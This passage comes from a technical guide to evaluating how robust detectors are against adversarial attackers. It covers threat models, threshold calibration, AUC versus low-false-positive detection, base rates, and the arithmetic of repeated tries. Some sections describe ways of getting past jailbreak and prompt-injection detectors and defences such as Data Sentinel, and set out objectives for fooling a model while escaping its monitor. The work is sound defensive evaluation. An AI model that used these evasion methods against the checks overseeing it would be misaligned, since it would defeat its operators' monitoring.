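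Whether an attacker needs an insider depends on where the detector runs. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) points out that antivirus vendors install signatures and trained models on their customers' machines, where an attacker can extract them. Network intrusion detectors are closer to the case Miller and colleagues describe. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that outsiders do not have a deployed detector's internals and that operators do not design these systems for outsiders to query.

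The two sides are closer on secrecy than they appear. Miller and colleagues point out that a defender can choose randomly among several detectors for each input, so that even an insider cannot predict which one will run. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A fresh random choice meets both conditions. A fixed random number added to every output fails, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction. An evaluator should therefore tell the attacker which detectors are in the pool and how often each one runs, and withhold only which one is chosen for each input. The trained parameters of a single detector are a poor secret by these criteria, because replacing them means retraining and every answered query may reveal something about them.

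Fairness is the weakest argument that Miller and colleagues make, since one side of the contest is a criminal. Their argument from realism is stronger. An operator planning next month's staffing needs an estimate for the attackers who will probably turn up, and most of those will not have studied the detector. Carlini and colleagues are right that measuring a detector against such attackers cannot support a claim of robustness, but they go too far if they mean that nobody should measure this. Many researchers proposing defences have claimed robustness from such measurements.

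### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence that anyone outside research uses the attacks that researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's deployed phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. The great majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

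This evidence has gaps. Successful evasions may go unreported. The phishing sample held only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have missed any page that an attacker had optimised until the detector confidently passed it. The paper is suitably careful about whether real attackers compute gradients, saying "We cannot prove it (yet)".

An attacker also doesn't need gradients to find the same weaknesses. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best. The paper's own attack searches in much the same way but uses the gradient to decide which changes to try. A gradient-based test can therefore stand in for a patient attacker who guesses, although it will usually find evasions with less work.

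Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many adversarial threats do not justify the expense of a robust model, either because an attack is unlikely or because a safeguard outside the model works better. They still see value in "lab" threat models for understanding what models can do, and want separate benchmarks for practical use. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* reports a survey of 271 industry practitioners. All the threat models that researchers commonly study applied to some real use of AI, but researchers often gave the attacker information that is seldom available in practice.

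A defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge is still worth having, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, because such attackers are more common. An operator can account for this by reporting the known-attack rate alongside the worst-case rate.

### Testing the system around the detector

Another objection to the usual worst-case test is that it often attacks the wrong thing. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) says it is unclear how the standard test of a single neural network applies to real deployments, and notes that attackers have other methods besides altering inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a stack of layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block bulk activity, including floods of test queries. Few events reach the last layer, and the system does not react immediately, which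 makes it hard for a spammer to learn from the response.

Testing one component at a time can make a system look stronger or weaker than it is. Suppose a file scanner and a behaviour monitor each catch 60% of an attack's files, and the system flags a file if either one does. Separate tests would give the same two 60% results whether the system catches 60% of the files (both catch the same ones), 84% (their misses are independent) or 100% (each catches everything the other misses).

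Now suppose the scanner can also clear a file, so that the monitor never sees it. If the attacker gets 30% of the files cleared, the system can catch at most 70%, even if the monitor alone would have caught 95%. Many real pipelines clear files early to save time. Ponte and colleagues built one in which matching signatures takes hundredths of a second, a model that reads the file takes a fraction of a second, and running the file under observation takes several seconds. If the model's estimated probability of malware is below a low cut-off, the system accepts the file without running it. They found that this saved computation but gave attackers another target.

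Researchers tested the whole pipeline against four attackers. The first knew nothing of the pipeline's internals and worked against a substitute. The second had the signatures, the third had the middle model, and the fourth had both. Better-informed attackers evaded the system more effectively, and the tests exposed weaknesses that do not appear when each detector is examined alone.

Even the fourth attacker falls short of the worst case, because none of the four knew the thresholds in use or attacked the final stage. The researchers knew of no stable tools for attacking that stage. The results should therefore be classed under limited knowledge. Most evaluators who test a complete system will face the same shortage of tools and must choose between a thorough attack on one part and a weaker attack on the whole. An evaluator who has the resources for both should run both, and state which component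 or system each detection rate describes.

### A written threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, may do, knows and can spend. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim about a defence is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. A spammer who may change anything can always get through by sending an honest letter. Here is a complete threat model for a worst-case test of an invented spam filter:

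| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | An advertisement reaches the inbox |
| Starting inputs | 1,000 recent spam messages, including any that the filter already misses |
| Permitted changes | Add up to 20 words and remove none |
| Validity check | A reader can still tell what is for sale and how to buy it |
| Training data, features and algorithm | Known |
| Parameters and threshold | Known |
| Queries | Unlimited, on a private copy of the filter |
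| Computing and labour | One workstation and one skilled person for two weeks |
| What the builder had | Spam received before 1 March and nothing from this attack |

**Goal.** Biggio and Roli distinguish three kinds of harm an attacker may seek: getting hostile inputs through while the system otherwise works normally, making the system useless to honest users, and extracting private information from it. A detection rate measures only the first. A rival who tricks a mail filter into blocking a company's honest mail is also a real threat, but measuring it requires a different test. The threat model should avoid the word "targeted", because Biggio and Roli use it for attacks on particular users or inputs, while the guide by Carlini and colleagues uses it for attacks that force a particular wrong label.

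**Permitted changes.** Let Φ(*x*) be the set of altered versions of a hostile input *x* that the attacker may send and that still work, *s* the detector's score and *t* its threshold. For *n* starting inputs,

worst-case detection rate = (1/*n*) Σ min over *x*′ in Φ(*x*) of 1[*s*(*x*′) ≥ *t*],

where the sum runs over the starting inputs and 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. An input counts as detected only if the detector flags every permitted version of it. The formula has no definite value until someone specifies Φ, and a larger Φ can only lower the rate.

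For images, researchers usually define Φ by a limit on how much each pixel may change. That limit makes no sense for a program, which an attacker may alter heavily as long as it still does its work. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compares two attackers with the same goal. The first has full access to the model and alters the list of numbers that the detector computes from a file. The second lacks that access and alters the Windows program itself, within the rules of the file format, so that it still runs. The first attacker's altered list may not correspond to any working program, so a success there reveals a weakness in the model but does not show that a working program can evade the detector.

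The attacker must also keep to Φ. If a builder claims that a filter resists 20 added words, someone who defeats it with 150 has learned something useful about the filter but has not refuted the claim.

Biggio and Roli describe the attacker's knowledge by four components: the training data *D*, the feature set *X*, the learning algorithm *f* and the trained parameters *w*. An attacker who lacks one of these uses a substitute or an estimate instead.

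| Attacker | Data *D* | Features *X* | Algorithm *f* | Parameters *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Limited knowledge, substitute data | Substitute | Known | Known | Estimate |
| Limited knowledge, substitute learner | Substitute | Known | Substitute | Estimate |
| Zero knowledge | Substitute | Partly known | Substitute | Estimate |

The zero-knowledge attacker in this scheme can query the system and learn from its outputs, unlike Carlini and Wagner's attacker of the same name, who does not know that a detector exists. An evaluator should therefore write out the row instead of using the name. The threshold should have its own entry, because an attacker can have the model without knowing the threshold. Ponte and colleagues' two best-informed attackers had to guess it by choosing a threshold that gave 1% false positives on other data.

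The four components do not cover every kind of access. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, propose a more general way to compare attackers, based on the mathematics of ordered sets. They sort information into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. One piece of information ranks above another if the attacker can efficiently work out the second from the first. For example, parameters rank above scores because an attacker who has the model can run it to get the scores. Scores rank above bare decisions because the highest score determines the decision.

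Some attackers cannot be ranked by what they know. If one attacker sees only the scores and another knows only the type of network that produced them, neither can work out what the other knows. So neither is stronger, and they cannot both be placed on a single scale from black-box to white-box. The evaluator then has to test both attackers, or one attacker who has both pieces of information.

The defence category matters most for detectors. It ranges from knowing which defences might be in place, to knowing the method, to knowing both the method and its parameters. Fenaux and Kerschbaum gathered 83 recent papers on attacks against image classifiers, and none of the attacks used information about a defence. A builder who downloads a well-known attack and runs it unchanged will therefore usually be testing against an attacker who knows nothing about the detector, however much that attacker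 knows about the classifier.

Their survey also illustrates why a threat model has to state which changes the attacker may make as well as what the attacker knows. On undefended classifiers of everyday photographs, one attack that saw only the classifier's decisions succeeded 99.5% of the time, while attacks with access to all the classifier's parameters succeeded 95.6% to 100% of the time. Since extra knowledge cannot make an attacker weaker, the overlap must come from other differences between the attacks, such as their search methods and the changes they could make to the image.

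The written threat model should also include what the builder knows. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers state the assumptions on both sides, because the same person often designs the defence, the attack and the experiment, and may carry information from one to another without noticing. The table's last row also distinguishes a worst-case test from a train-on-test run.

**Budget.** Researchers usually measure an attacker's budget in queries. Ponte and colleagues, for instance, allowed up to 500 per attack. Queries are easy to count but leave out the attacker's labour. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of the field. For a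 criminal in a hurry, the third-placed team's method may well have been the better choice, despite using more queries. In their review of research papers, Apruzzese and colleagues found only three that estimated the cost of an attack in money, and none of those included human effort.

The statement should also distinguish the attacker's limits from the evaluator's. If a service locks an account after 500 queries, a cap of 500 per account is part of the threat model, and the evaluator must ask how many accounts an attacker could open. If the evaluator stops at 500 queries because the money has run out, real attackers could send more, and the measured detection rate may be too high. In the table above, the two weeks on one workstation are the evaluator's limit.

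### Checking that the altered input still works

The validity check determines which altered inputs belong in Φ, so the evaluator must choose it before the attack begins. Without this check, an attacker can score well by sending inputs that no longer work as attacks.

The cross-site scripting study by Pasini and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, shows what a checker adds. On an ordinary test, each of their three neural-network detectors caught all 901 hostile inputs and raised only about three false alarms on 902 harmless ones. The attacker was a program that learned by trial and error which alterations got past a detector. It earned 10 points for an evasion and lost one point each time the detector caught it. In a second version, it lost two points whenever the checker no longer found an attack in the input as the detector would read it. The rates below are averages over ten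 separately trained attackers.

| Detector | Evasion rate without the checker | Share of those evasions that no longer worked | Evasion rate with the checker in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 99.73% | 7.07% | 97.37% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 98.62% | 6.34% | 98.13% |
| Convolutional network | 98.25% | 6.36% | 96.89% |

Removing the broken inputs from the first column leaves about 92–93% for each detector. That is the figure to report for the first attacker.

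An evaluator should count evasions by checking whether the input contains an attack as sent, before the detector preprocesses it. The detectors' preprocessing garbled most of the first attacker's inputs, and 93–98% of those that evaded detection no longer contained a recognisable attack afterwards. These still count as evasions because, as Pasini and colleagues point out, preprocessing alters only the detector's copy. The victim's browser receives the original, so the input still achieves the attacker's purpose. Checking the preprocessed copy helps to explain the evasions.

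The explanation suggested a simple repair. Blank markers for unfamiliar fragments made up 44–47% of what the detectors read in the first attacker's evading inputs, compared with around 6% in unaltered attacks. Rejecting inputs with unusually many blanks would stop most of what the first attacker sent, but it would do little against the second attacker, whose inputs contained only about 2% blanks and evaded the detectors nearly as often. A builder who tested the repair only on the first attacker's inputs would have reported a large improvement and missed this weakness.

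The checker can make mistakes, and Pasini and colleagues acknowledge that a different design could give different counts. They first ran theirs on the original data and kept only examples whose labels it confirmed, so that every attack worked before the attacker altered it. Evaluators in other fields can do the same with a check that suits the attack, such as running the altered malware in isolation or asking readers what an altered advertisement is selling. They should also inspect a sample of the inputs the checker rejects, because every working attack it wrongly discards makes the detector look better than it is.

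## Fixing the threshold and the error measures before the attack

The evaluator should choose the detector's threshold after the threat model is written and before anyone runs an attack. The usual method needs only harmless inputs. The evaluator collects some that weren't used in training, scores them with the detector, and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores. The detector will then flag about 5% of harmless inputs from the same source. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the evaluator uses the 99th percentile.

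No hostile input enters this calculation, so the threshold is the same for every attack. Tuning it separately for each attack changes the evaluation setting. At a threshold of 60, the filter in the twenty-email example caught 70% of the original spam and 40% of the spam that senders had padded to lower its score by 20 points. If the evaluator lowers the threshold to 40 for the padded spam, the filter catches 70% of that too, and padding appears to do no damage. But at 40 the filter also flags three of the ten harmless emails. An operator could use both thresholds only by knowing in advance which spam was coming, so this is an oracle test, or a train-on-test run if the evaluator chose 40 by looking at the same spam used to score the filter.

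### Luck in the calibration sample

Suppose the evaluator has 200 harmless emails and sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score. The filter flags exactly 5% of those 200, but its false-positive rate on future mail depends on which 200 the evaluator collected. With *n* calibration inputs and the threshold at the *k*th-highest score, the false-positive rate on future inputs follows a Beta distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*, provided that future inputs come from the same source and no scores tie.

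| Calibration inputs | Intended rate | Range containing the true rate 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5% | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 4.6% to 5.4% |
| 200 | 1% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) checks this formula on a collection of house-number photographs. The test splits the collection into calibration sets of 10,000 and measures the realised rate for each set on the remaining 521,131 photographs. The results closely match the predicted distribution.

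The usual guarantee for such a threshold therefore holds only on average over many calibration sets. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out that this is of little help to a company with only one set, which may be an unlucky draw. They derive stricter thresholds that keep within the limit with a probability the user chooses. For the 200 emails, a simple version moves the threshold up from the tenth-highest score to the sixth-highest, which gives a 94% chance that the true false-alarm rate is 5% or less. The filter then flags only about 3% of harmless mail on average, but the higher threshold also lowers the detection rate.

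### Harmless data from the wrong source

A larger sample does not help if its prompts are unlike those the detector will see in use. *Beyond AUROC*, the study of jailbreak detectors, measures how much the source of the sample matters. It tests four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, and a simpler one that looks for improbable text, on four older open chat models and twelve families of jailbreak. It sets each threshold once on a curated sample of 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy written instructions, and once on a deployment-like sample of about 1,000 prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts typed by real users. The thresholds are meant to give false positive rates of 5% and 1%, and the study measures the actual rates on 500 other ToxicChat prompts.

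The table gives results for two of the detectors. MTK compares a prompt's internal representation with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half harmless and half malicious. The linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the same 1,600 prompts. Detection rates are averages over the twelve families, and the intended false-positive rate is 5% except in the last column.

| Detector and chat model | False positives, curated threshold | Detection, curated threshold | False positives, real-user threshold | Detection, real-user threshold | Detection at an intended 1% |
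|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK, Llama-2 | 23.6% | 96.5% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 11.6% | 93.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe, Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Linear probe, Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 3.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |

The curated threshold was much too low for real users. On Llama-2, MTK flagged nearly a quarter of their harmless prompts. Raising the threshold to correct this lowered its detection rate by almost 40 percentage points, even though the detector and the attacks were the same. The small calibration sample cannot explain the gap. By the study's estimate, chance would plausibly produce a false-positive rate of at most about 9% with 200 calibration prompts, and MTK still did better when calibrated on equally small samples of real-user prompts. On a second collection of real conversations, the curated thresholds gave false-positive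 rates above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and chat model.

The study's attackers are non-adaptive, so even the low figures in the last column are not worst-case rates.

The stored prompts matter as well as the calibration prompts. When the researchers redrew MTK's 1,600 prompts and kept everything else fixed, its detection of one jailbreak family on the Mistral chat model ranged from 0% to 100%. Adding stored prompts that resembled this family raised detection of the family on Llama-3 from 0.2% to 100%, but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to about 73–76%. A builder who uses a detector of this kind should test several draws and report the spread.

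Other detectors are also sensitive to the source of harmless data. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) kept each detector's threshold fixed and tested the detectors on harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injection. One detector, ProtectAI-v2, flagged 46% of them. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested the same detector on text that an AI agent's tools return, such as calendar entries and payment records. At its default threshold, the detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, 1.2% of emails and 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from the AgentDojo benchmark.

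Liu's results also show why a report has to say whether its false-positive rate counts tool outputs or tasks. An agent calls several tools during one task, and a single false alarm can stop the whole task. On the same data, ProtectAI-v2 had a false-positive rate of 30.1% per output and 69.1% per task. A user who wants to get something done will care about the per-task rate. In a separate comparison at 1% false positives, Liu acknowledges that the results look better than they should because each threshold is set on the same harmless inputs used for scoring. A real operator would have to choose the threshold in advance.

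### A high AUC with a low detection rate

The AUC hides much of this, because it averages the detection rate over every possible false-positive rate:

AUC = ∫₀¹ TPR(*f*) d*f*,

where TPR(*f*) is the detection rate at false-positive rate *f*. The stretch between 0 and 1% makes up one hundredth of the range, so it can add at most one percentage point to the AUC. A detector can fail completely there and still have an AUC of up to 99%.

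E1 and E2 are two invented detectors. E1 scores every hostile input above 98% of harmless inputs and below the other 2%. E2 scores 30% of hostile inputs above every harmless input and scores the rest as though they were harmless.

| Detector | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | 98% | 0% |
| E2 | 65% | 30.7% |

E2 is the better choice for an operator who can tolerate only 1% false positives, but if 3% were acceptable, E1 would be excellent because it would catch everything.

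Real detectors behave like E1. On Llama-3, MTK has an AUC of 91.8% against SAA, a jailbreak family that appends an optimised string to a request, but it catches only 0.2% of SAA prompts at a threshold meant to give 5% false positives. On Llama-2, MTK's detection rate on SAA rises from 11.4% to 100% as the realised false-positive rate rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, because the attack's scores are bunched just below the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* tested 16 pairings of an internal-signal detector with a chat model. In 11 of them, at least one sizeable attack family had an AUC of 85% or more but a detection rate below 20%.

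Researchers had already debated this for membership inference, in which someone tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, examined a simple method that guessed correctly 60% of the time when half the records were members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it identified no members. They recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, together with an ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which make the results at low false-positive rates easier to see. The same advice applies to detectors, but the AUC can still help explain a low detection rate. If the AUC is low, the scores separate attacks from harmless inputs poorly, and no threshold will give good detection across the range. If it is high, the builder may be able to fix the problem by reducing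 the already small number of harmless inputs that score above the attack.

### Succeeding and escaping at once

A missed attack does no harm if it would have failed anyway, for example because an altered image did not fool the classifier. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) calls the detection rate insufficient on its own for this reason, and proposes counting the attacks that are both successful and undetected. Two different rates use that count:

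- The bypass rate is the number of successful, undetected attacks divided by the number of successful attacks.
- The joint rate is the number of successful, undetected attacks divided by the number of attempts. It equals the attack's success rate against the classifier multiplied by the bypass rate.

The joint rate is the attacker's success rate per attempt, so it is the figure to report for the whole system. It should be reported with the rates at which the attack fools the classifier and evades the detector, because the joint rate alone doesn't show whether the detector stopped any attacks. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) defines a joint rate measured at a stated false-positive rate, and notes that 94% could mean an attack that fools the classifier 94% of the time and is never caught, or one that always fools it and is caught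 6% of the time.

The two factors often pull against each other as the attack gets stronger. These figures are invented:

| Attack strength | Fools the classifier | Bypass rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 45% | 9% |
| Middling | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| Strong | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

An evaluator who tested only the strong version of the attack would report that fewer than one attempt in ten gets through, but an attacker who can choose would use the medium-strength version and succeed almost one time in four.

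The result that Miller and colleagues review, in which a fully informed attacker's joint success peaked at about 25%, has this shape. *When Not to Classify* (2017) reports the original experiment, in which strength was the size of the change to the image. At a strength of 2.5, fewer than 40% of attempts fooled the classifier and more than 40% of those escaped the detector, so the joint rate was probably around 16%. The joint rate peaked at a strength of roughly 2.9.

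Two details of the experiment make the 25% less reassuring. First, the researchers had set the detector's false-positive rate at 14%, which few operators would accept, and a threshold with fewer false positives would have let more attacks through. Second, Miller and colleagues infer that the detector caught about three-quarters of the images that fooled the classifier, because nearly all the images did fool it. That holds at the peak only if the success rate against the classifier rose from under 40% to nearly 100% between strengths of 2.5 and 2.9. If it had reached only 60%, say, the detector would have caught 58% of the images that fooled the classifier, and many of the other attempts would have failed because they did not fool the classifier.

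A stronger attack is sometimes harder to detect. In *Malware Evasion Attack and Defense* (2019), the detector is the classifier itself, so the attacker has to fool only one model. The attack made malware look harmless by adding calls to system functions, and the detection rate fell steadily as it added more. With 12 added features, the detector caught only 9.9% of 28,874 malware samples. Adding features at random had no such effect. An evaluator cannot know beforehand whether a stronger attack will be easier or harder to detect, so they have to run the attack across the whole permitted range of strengths at one fixed threshold and report the strength that works best for the attacker.

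A jailbreak prompt that evades the detector may still fail to produce a harmful answer, so evaluations need to check for success separately. *Beyond AUROC* reports how often attack prompts are detected and makes no claim about harm prevented. When the researchers read 40 answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of containing something a person could act on.

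### When attacks are rare

Even a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate leaves out how common attacks are. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, and the detector has a false-positive rate of 5%. It raises 4,995 false alarms on the 99,900 harmless inputs. Precision is the share of alarms that are real attacks:

precision = π*d* / [π*d* + (1 − π)*f*],

where π is the share of inputs that are attacks, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. D3, the invented detector from the comparison of the four settings, caught 82.5% of known attacks on average and 10% in the worst case.

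| Detection rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82.5% (known attacks) | 82.5 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 10% (worst case) | 10 | 4,995 | 0.2% |

Staff will find an attack in about one of every 60 alarms they investigate in the first case and one of every 500 in the second. The total number of alarms falls only from about 5,078 to 5,005, so nobody watching the length of the queue would notice that attackers had learned to evade the detector.

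The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of expecting most of a detector's alarms to be real because the detector is accurate. Cárdenas and Baras warn that an intrusion detector with perfect detection and 1% false positives can still overwhelm its operators with false alarms. For half of D3's alarms to be real at its 82.5% detection rate, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.08%. Because the true frequency of attack is seldom known, Cárdenas and Baras suggest plotting the detection rate against the share of alarms that are false, with a separate curve for each plausible frequency.

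Precision depends heavily on that frequency. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitoring language models, calculates precision assuming that 8% of queries are malicious, an estimate taken from earlier studies of deployed systems. At 8%, D3's precision on known attacks would be 59% instead of 1.6%. The difference comes entirely from π, which an attacker can change by attacking more or less often.

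*HALLMARK* (2026) gives a measured example from a field without an attacker. It tests how well language models spot faulty citations in papers. If 2% of citations are faulty, GPT-5.1's precision is 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flags are fine. Two models with detection rates of 89% or more had precision under 3% because they flagged so many good citations. This follows from the formula, in which precision at any given π depends only on the ratio *d*/*f*. Detectors therefore rank the same by precision however rare attacks are, though the precision may be too low for any of them to be usable.

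*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that studies reporting detection at a low false-positive rate overlook this. The objection is fair, but precision should not replace the two rates, because an evaluator can measure *d* and *f* in a test, while π depends on where the detector will be used. A report can give the two measured rates and then the precision at two or three stated values of π.

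### Fifty tries

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try has an independent chance *p* of evading the detector, the chance that at least one of *N* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If the detector catches 98% of tries, *p* is 2%, and the chance that an attacker evades it at least once in 50 tries is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The formula assumes that every hostile input has the same 2% chance. At the opposite extreme, 2% of inputs might always evade the detector and the rest never, and fifty tries would then succeed no more often than one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model the cases in between. They let the chance of success vary from one harmful request to the next according to a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. For large *N*, the share of requests that succeed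 at least once is then approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] *N*^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. If α = 0.4 and β = 19.6, the average chance per try is still 2%, but only about 40% of requests succeed within fifty tries. Variation between inputs always lowers the figure in this way, so applying the simple formula to an average success rate overstates the risk from repetition.

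After fitting the distribution to 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can depend on the number of tries. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on a single try but more successful by the fifteenth.

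More tries also give a careless success check more chances to be wrong. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test in which researchers repeated requests unchanged. The apparent success rate was 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and an estimated 42% when people read them. Repetition is also harder for the attacker if the operator blocks an account at its first alarm. Fifty tries against a detector that catches 98% of attacks may then require nearly fifty accounts.

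### How much a clean result proves

If a detector catches every attack in 300 independent trials, its true evasion rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no evasions is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the trials only just rule out a 1% rate at the 95% confidence level. In general, if there are no evasions in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the evasion rate is about 3/*n*. If every input did have a 1% chance of evading the detector on each try, an attacker with fifty tries would succeed about 40% of the time.

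The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. The best detector in Liu's comparison flagged none of 339 harmless AgentDojo outputs, so its true rate of false positives could be as high as about 0.9%. It could be higher still, because outputs from the same task resemble each other and so are not fully independent. Trials against a detector often have the same problem. An evaluator learns much less from 300 variations on ten starting emails than from 300 different emails.

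Detection rates on small attack families also need a confidence interval. One family in the jailbreak study had only 19 prompts. MTK detected 14 of them on Llama-2, a rate of 73.7%, with a 95% interval from about 49% to 91%. Such intervals account for chance in which inputs the evaluator sampled, but not for the possibility of a better attack.

### What a report must state

- The setting, the threat model, and which side moved last.
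- The source, date and number of the harmless inputs used for calibration, and whether each one is a message, a tool output or a whole task.
- The rule that set the threshold, with confirmation that the evaluator fixed it before the attack and used it for every attack.
- The intended false-positive rate, and the realised rate on separate harmless inputs like those the detector will meet in use.
- The detection rate for each attack family at that threshold, with the number of inputs. The AUC can go beside it.
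- The range of attack strengths tested, and the result at the strength that worked best for the attacker.
- The joint rate of succeeding and escaping, its two factors, and the number of attempts, including failed ones.
- The number of tries allowed per input, whether one success in any of them counts, and how the evaluator checked that a success was real.
- Precision at two or three stated frequencies of attack.
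- A confidence interval for every rate, or an upper bound where the evaluator saw no failures.

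## Worst-case runs: attacking the detector that will be deployed

Once the threshold and the error measures are fixed, the evaluator can attack the detector. A worst-case run has six steps:

1. Freeze the version of the detector that will go into service, including its preprocessing and its threshold.
2. Write an objective, a single number that falls as an altered input gets closer to the attacker's goal and as the detector finds it less suspicious.
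3. For each hostile input in the sample, search the permitted changes for the version with the lowest number.
4. Repeat the search with several attacks, at least one of them designed for this detector.
5. Run the results through the frozen system and check which ones get past the detector and still do what the attacker wants.
6. Count a starting input as lost if any of the attacks succeeded on it.

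If the builder repairs the detector after seeing the losses, the evaluator has to start over, because the old result applies to a detector that nobody will use.

### An objective with two parts

A spammer faces only the filter, so lowering the filter's score is enough as long as the advertisement stays readable. Many detectors guard a second model, such as an image classifier or an AI agent. The attacker then has to fool that model and escape the detector with the same input. Let ℓ(*x*′) measure how far the altered input *x*′ is from fooling the model, with values below zero meaning success, and let *s*(*x*′) be the detector's suspicion score. The simplest joint objective is

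minimise ℓ(*x*′) + λ*s*(*x*′) over *x*′ in Φ(*x*),

where Φ(*x*) is again the set of permitted versions of the hostile input *x*. The trade-off weight λ sets how much progress towards the goal the attacker will give up for a lower suspicion score. At λ = 0 the attack ignores the detector. If λ is very large, the search returns inputs that look perfectly innocent and achieve nothing. The best value depends on the units of the two terms and differs between inputs, so the evaluator has to try a range of weights on each input and keep any result that works.

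Even that can fail. Suppose a detector flags scores of 0.6 or more, and an image has only three permitted versions:

| Version | ℓ | *s* | Outcome | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 7 | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −4 | 0.90 | Fools the classifier but not the detector | −3.1 | 2.3 | 5 |
| Q | −1 | 0.50 | Fools both | −0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 0.05 | Fools the detector but not the classifier | 2.05 | 2.35 | 2.5 |

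The attacker wants Q, but no value of λ selects it. P has the lowest total for weights up to about 7, and R has the lowest total above that. An evaluator who relied on this objective would report no evasion, although one exists. The remedy is to stop rewarding each part once it is good enough:

minimise max(ℓ(*x*′), 0) + λ max(*s*(*x*′) − *t*, 0),

where *t* is the threshold. Q now scores 0, P scores 0.3λ and R scores 2, so Q wins whatever the weight. The evaluator should add a small margin to both parts, since the detector still flags an input that scores exactly *t*.

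Carlini and Wagner give the same warning from experience. They found that the most obvious objective often made a defence look much stronger than it was. Their own attack on image classifiers minimises

‖*x*′ − *x*‖² + *c*·ℓ(*x*′), with ℓ(*x*′) = max(max over *i* ≠ *r* of *Z*ᵢ(*x*′) − *Z*ᵣ(*x*′), −κ).

*Z*ᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class *i*, *r* is the wrong class the attacker wants, and κ is how far *r*'s score must lead every other class's before the attack stops widening the gap. The constant *c* is another trade-off weight, between success and the size of the change, and they find it by binary search. They use raw scores because probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude during a search, so a weight that suits one stage would be far too large or too small at another.

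Text needs a different kind of search because a prompt changes in whole words, and a small change of wording can alter a language model's behaviour unpredictably. *The Attacker Moves Second* therefore recommends methods that do not depend on gradients. These methods generate candidates, score them and use the best to generate more. A success-or-failure result would not show which failed attempts came closer to succeeding, so in one version a second language model grades each attempt from 1 to 10.

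The score can still have two parts. One of the defences in that study, Data Sentinel, gives a second model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, Data Sentinel flags the text. The attacker therefore needs the main model to produce a chosen output and the second model to repeat the key. For the score, the researchers added up how unlikely the desired response was under each model, multiplying the second model's part by 1.5. Their attack got past the defence in every case they tested.

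An automated attacker will also exploit mistakes in the objective. StruQ is a defence that trains a model to ignore planted instructions. An attacker that could choose its own target phrase raised its score against StruQ by repeating a string many times. Language models tend to continue repetitions, so the high score was no evidence about the defence. The researchers checked all their successful attacks by hand for this kind of fault.

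### Lost to any attack

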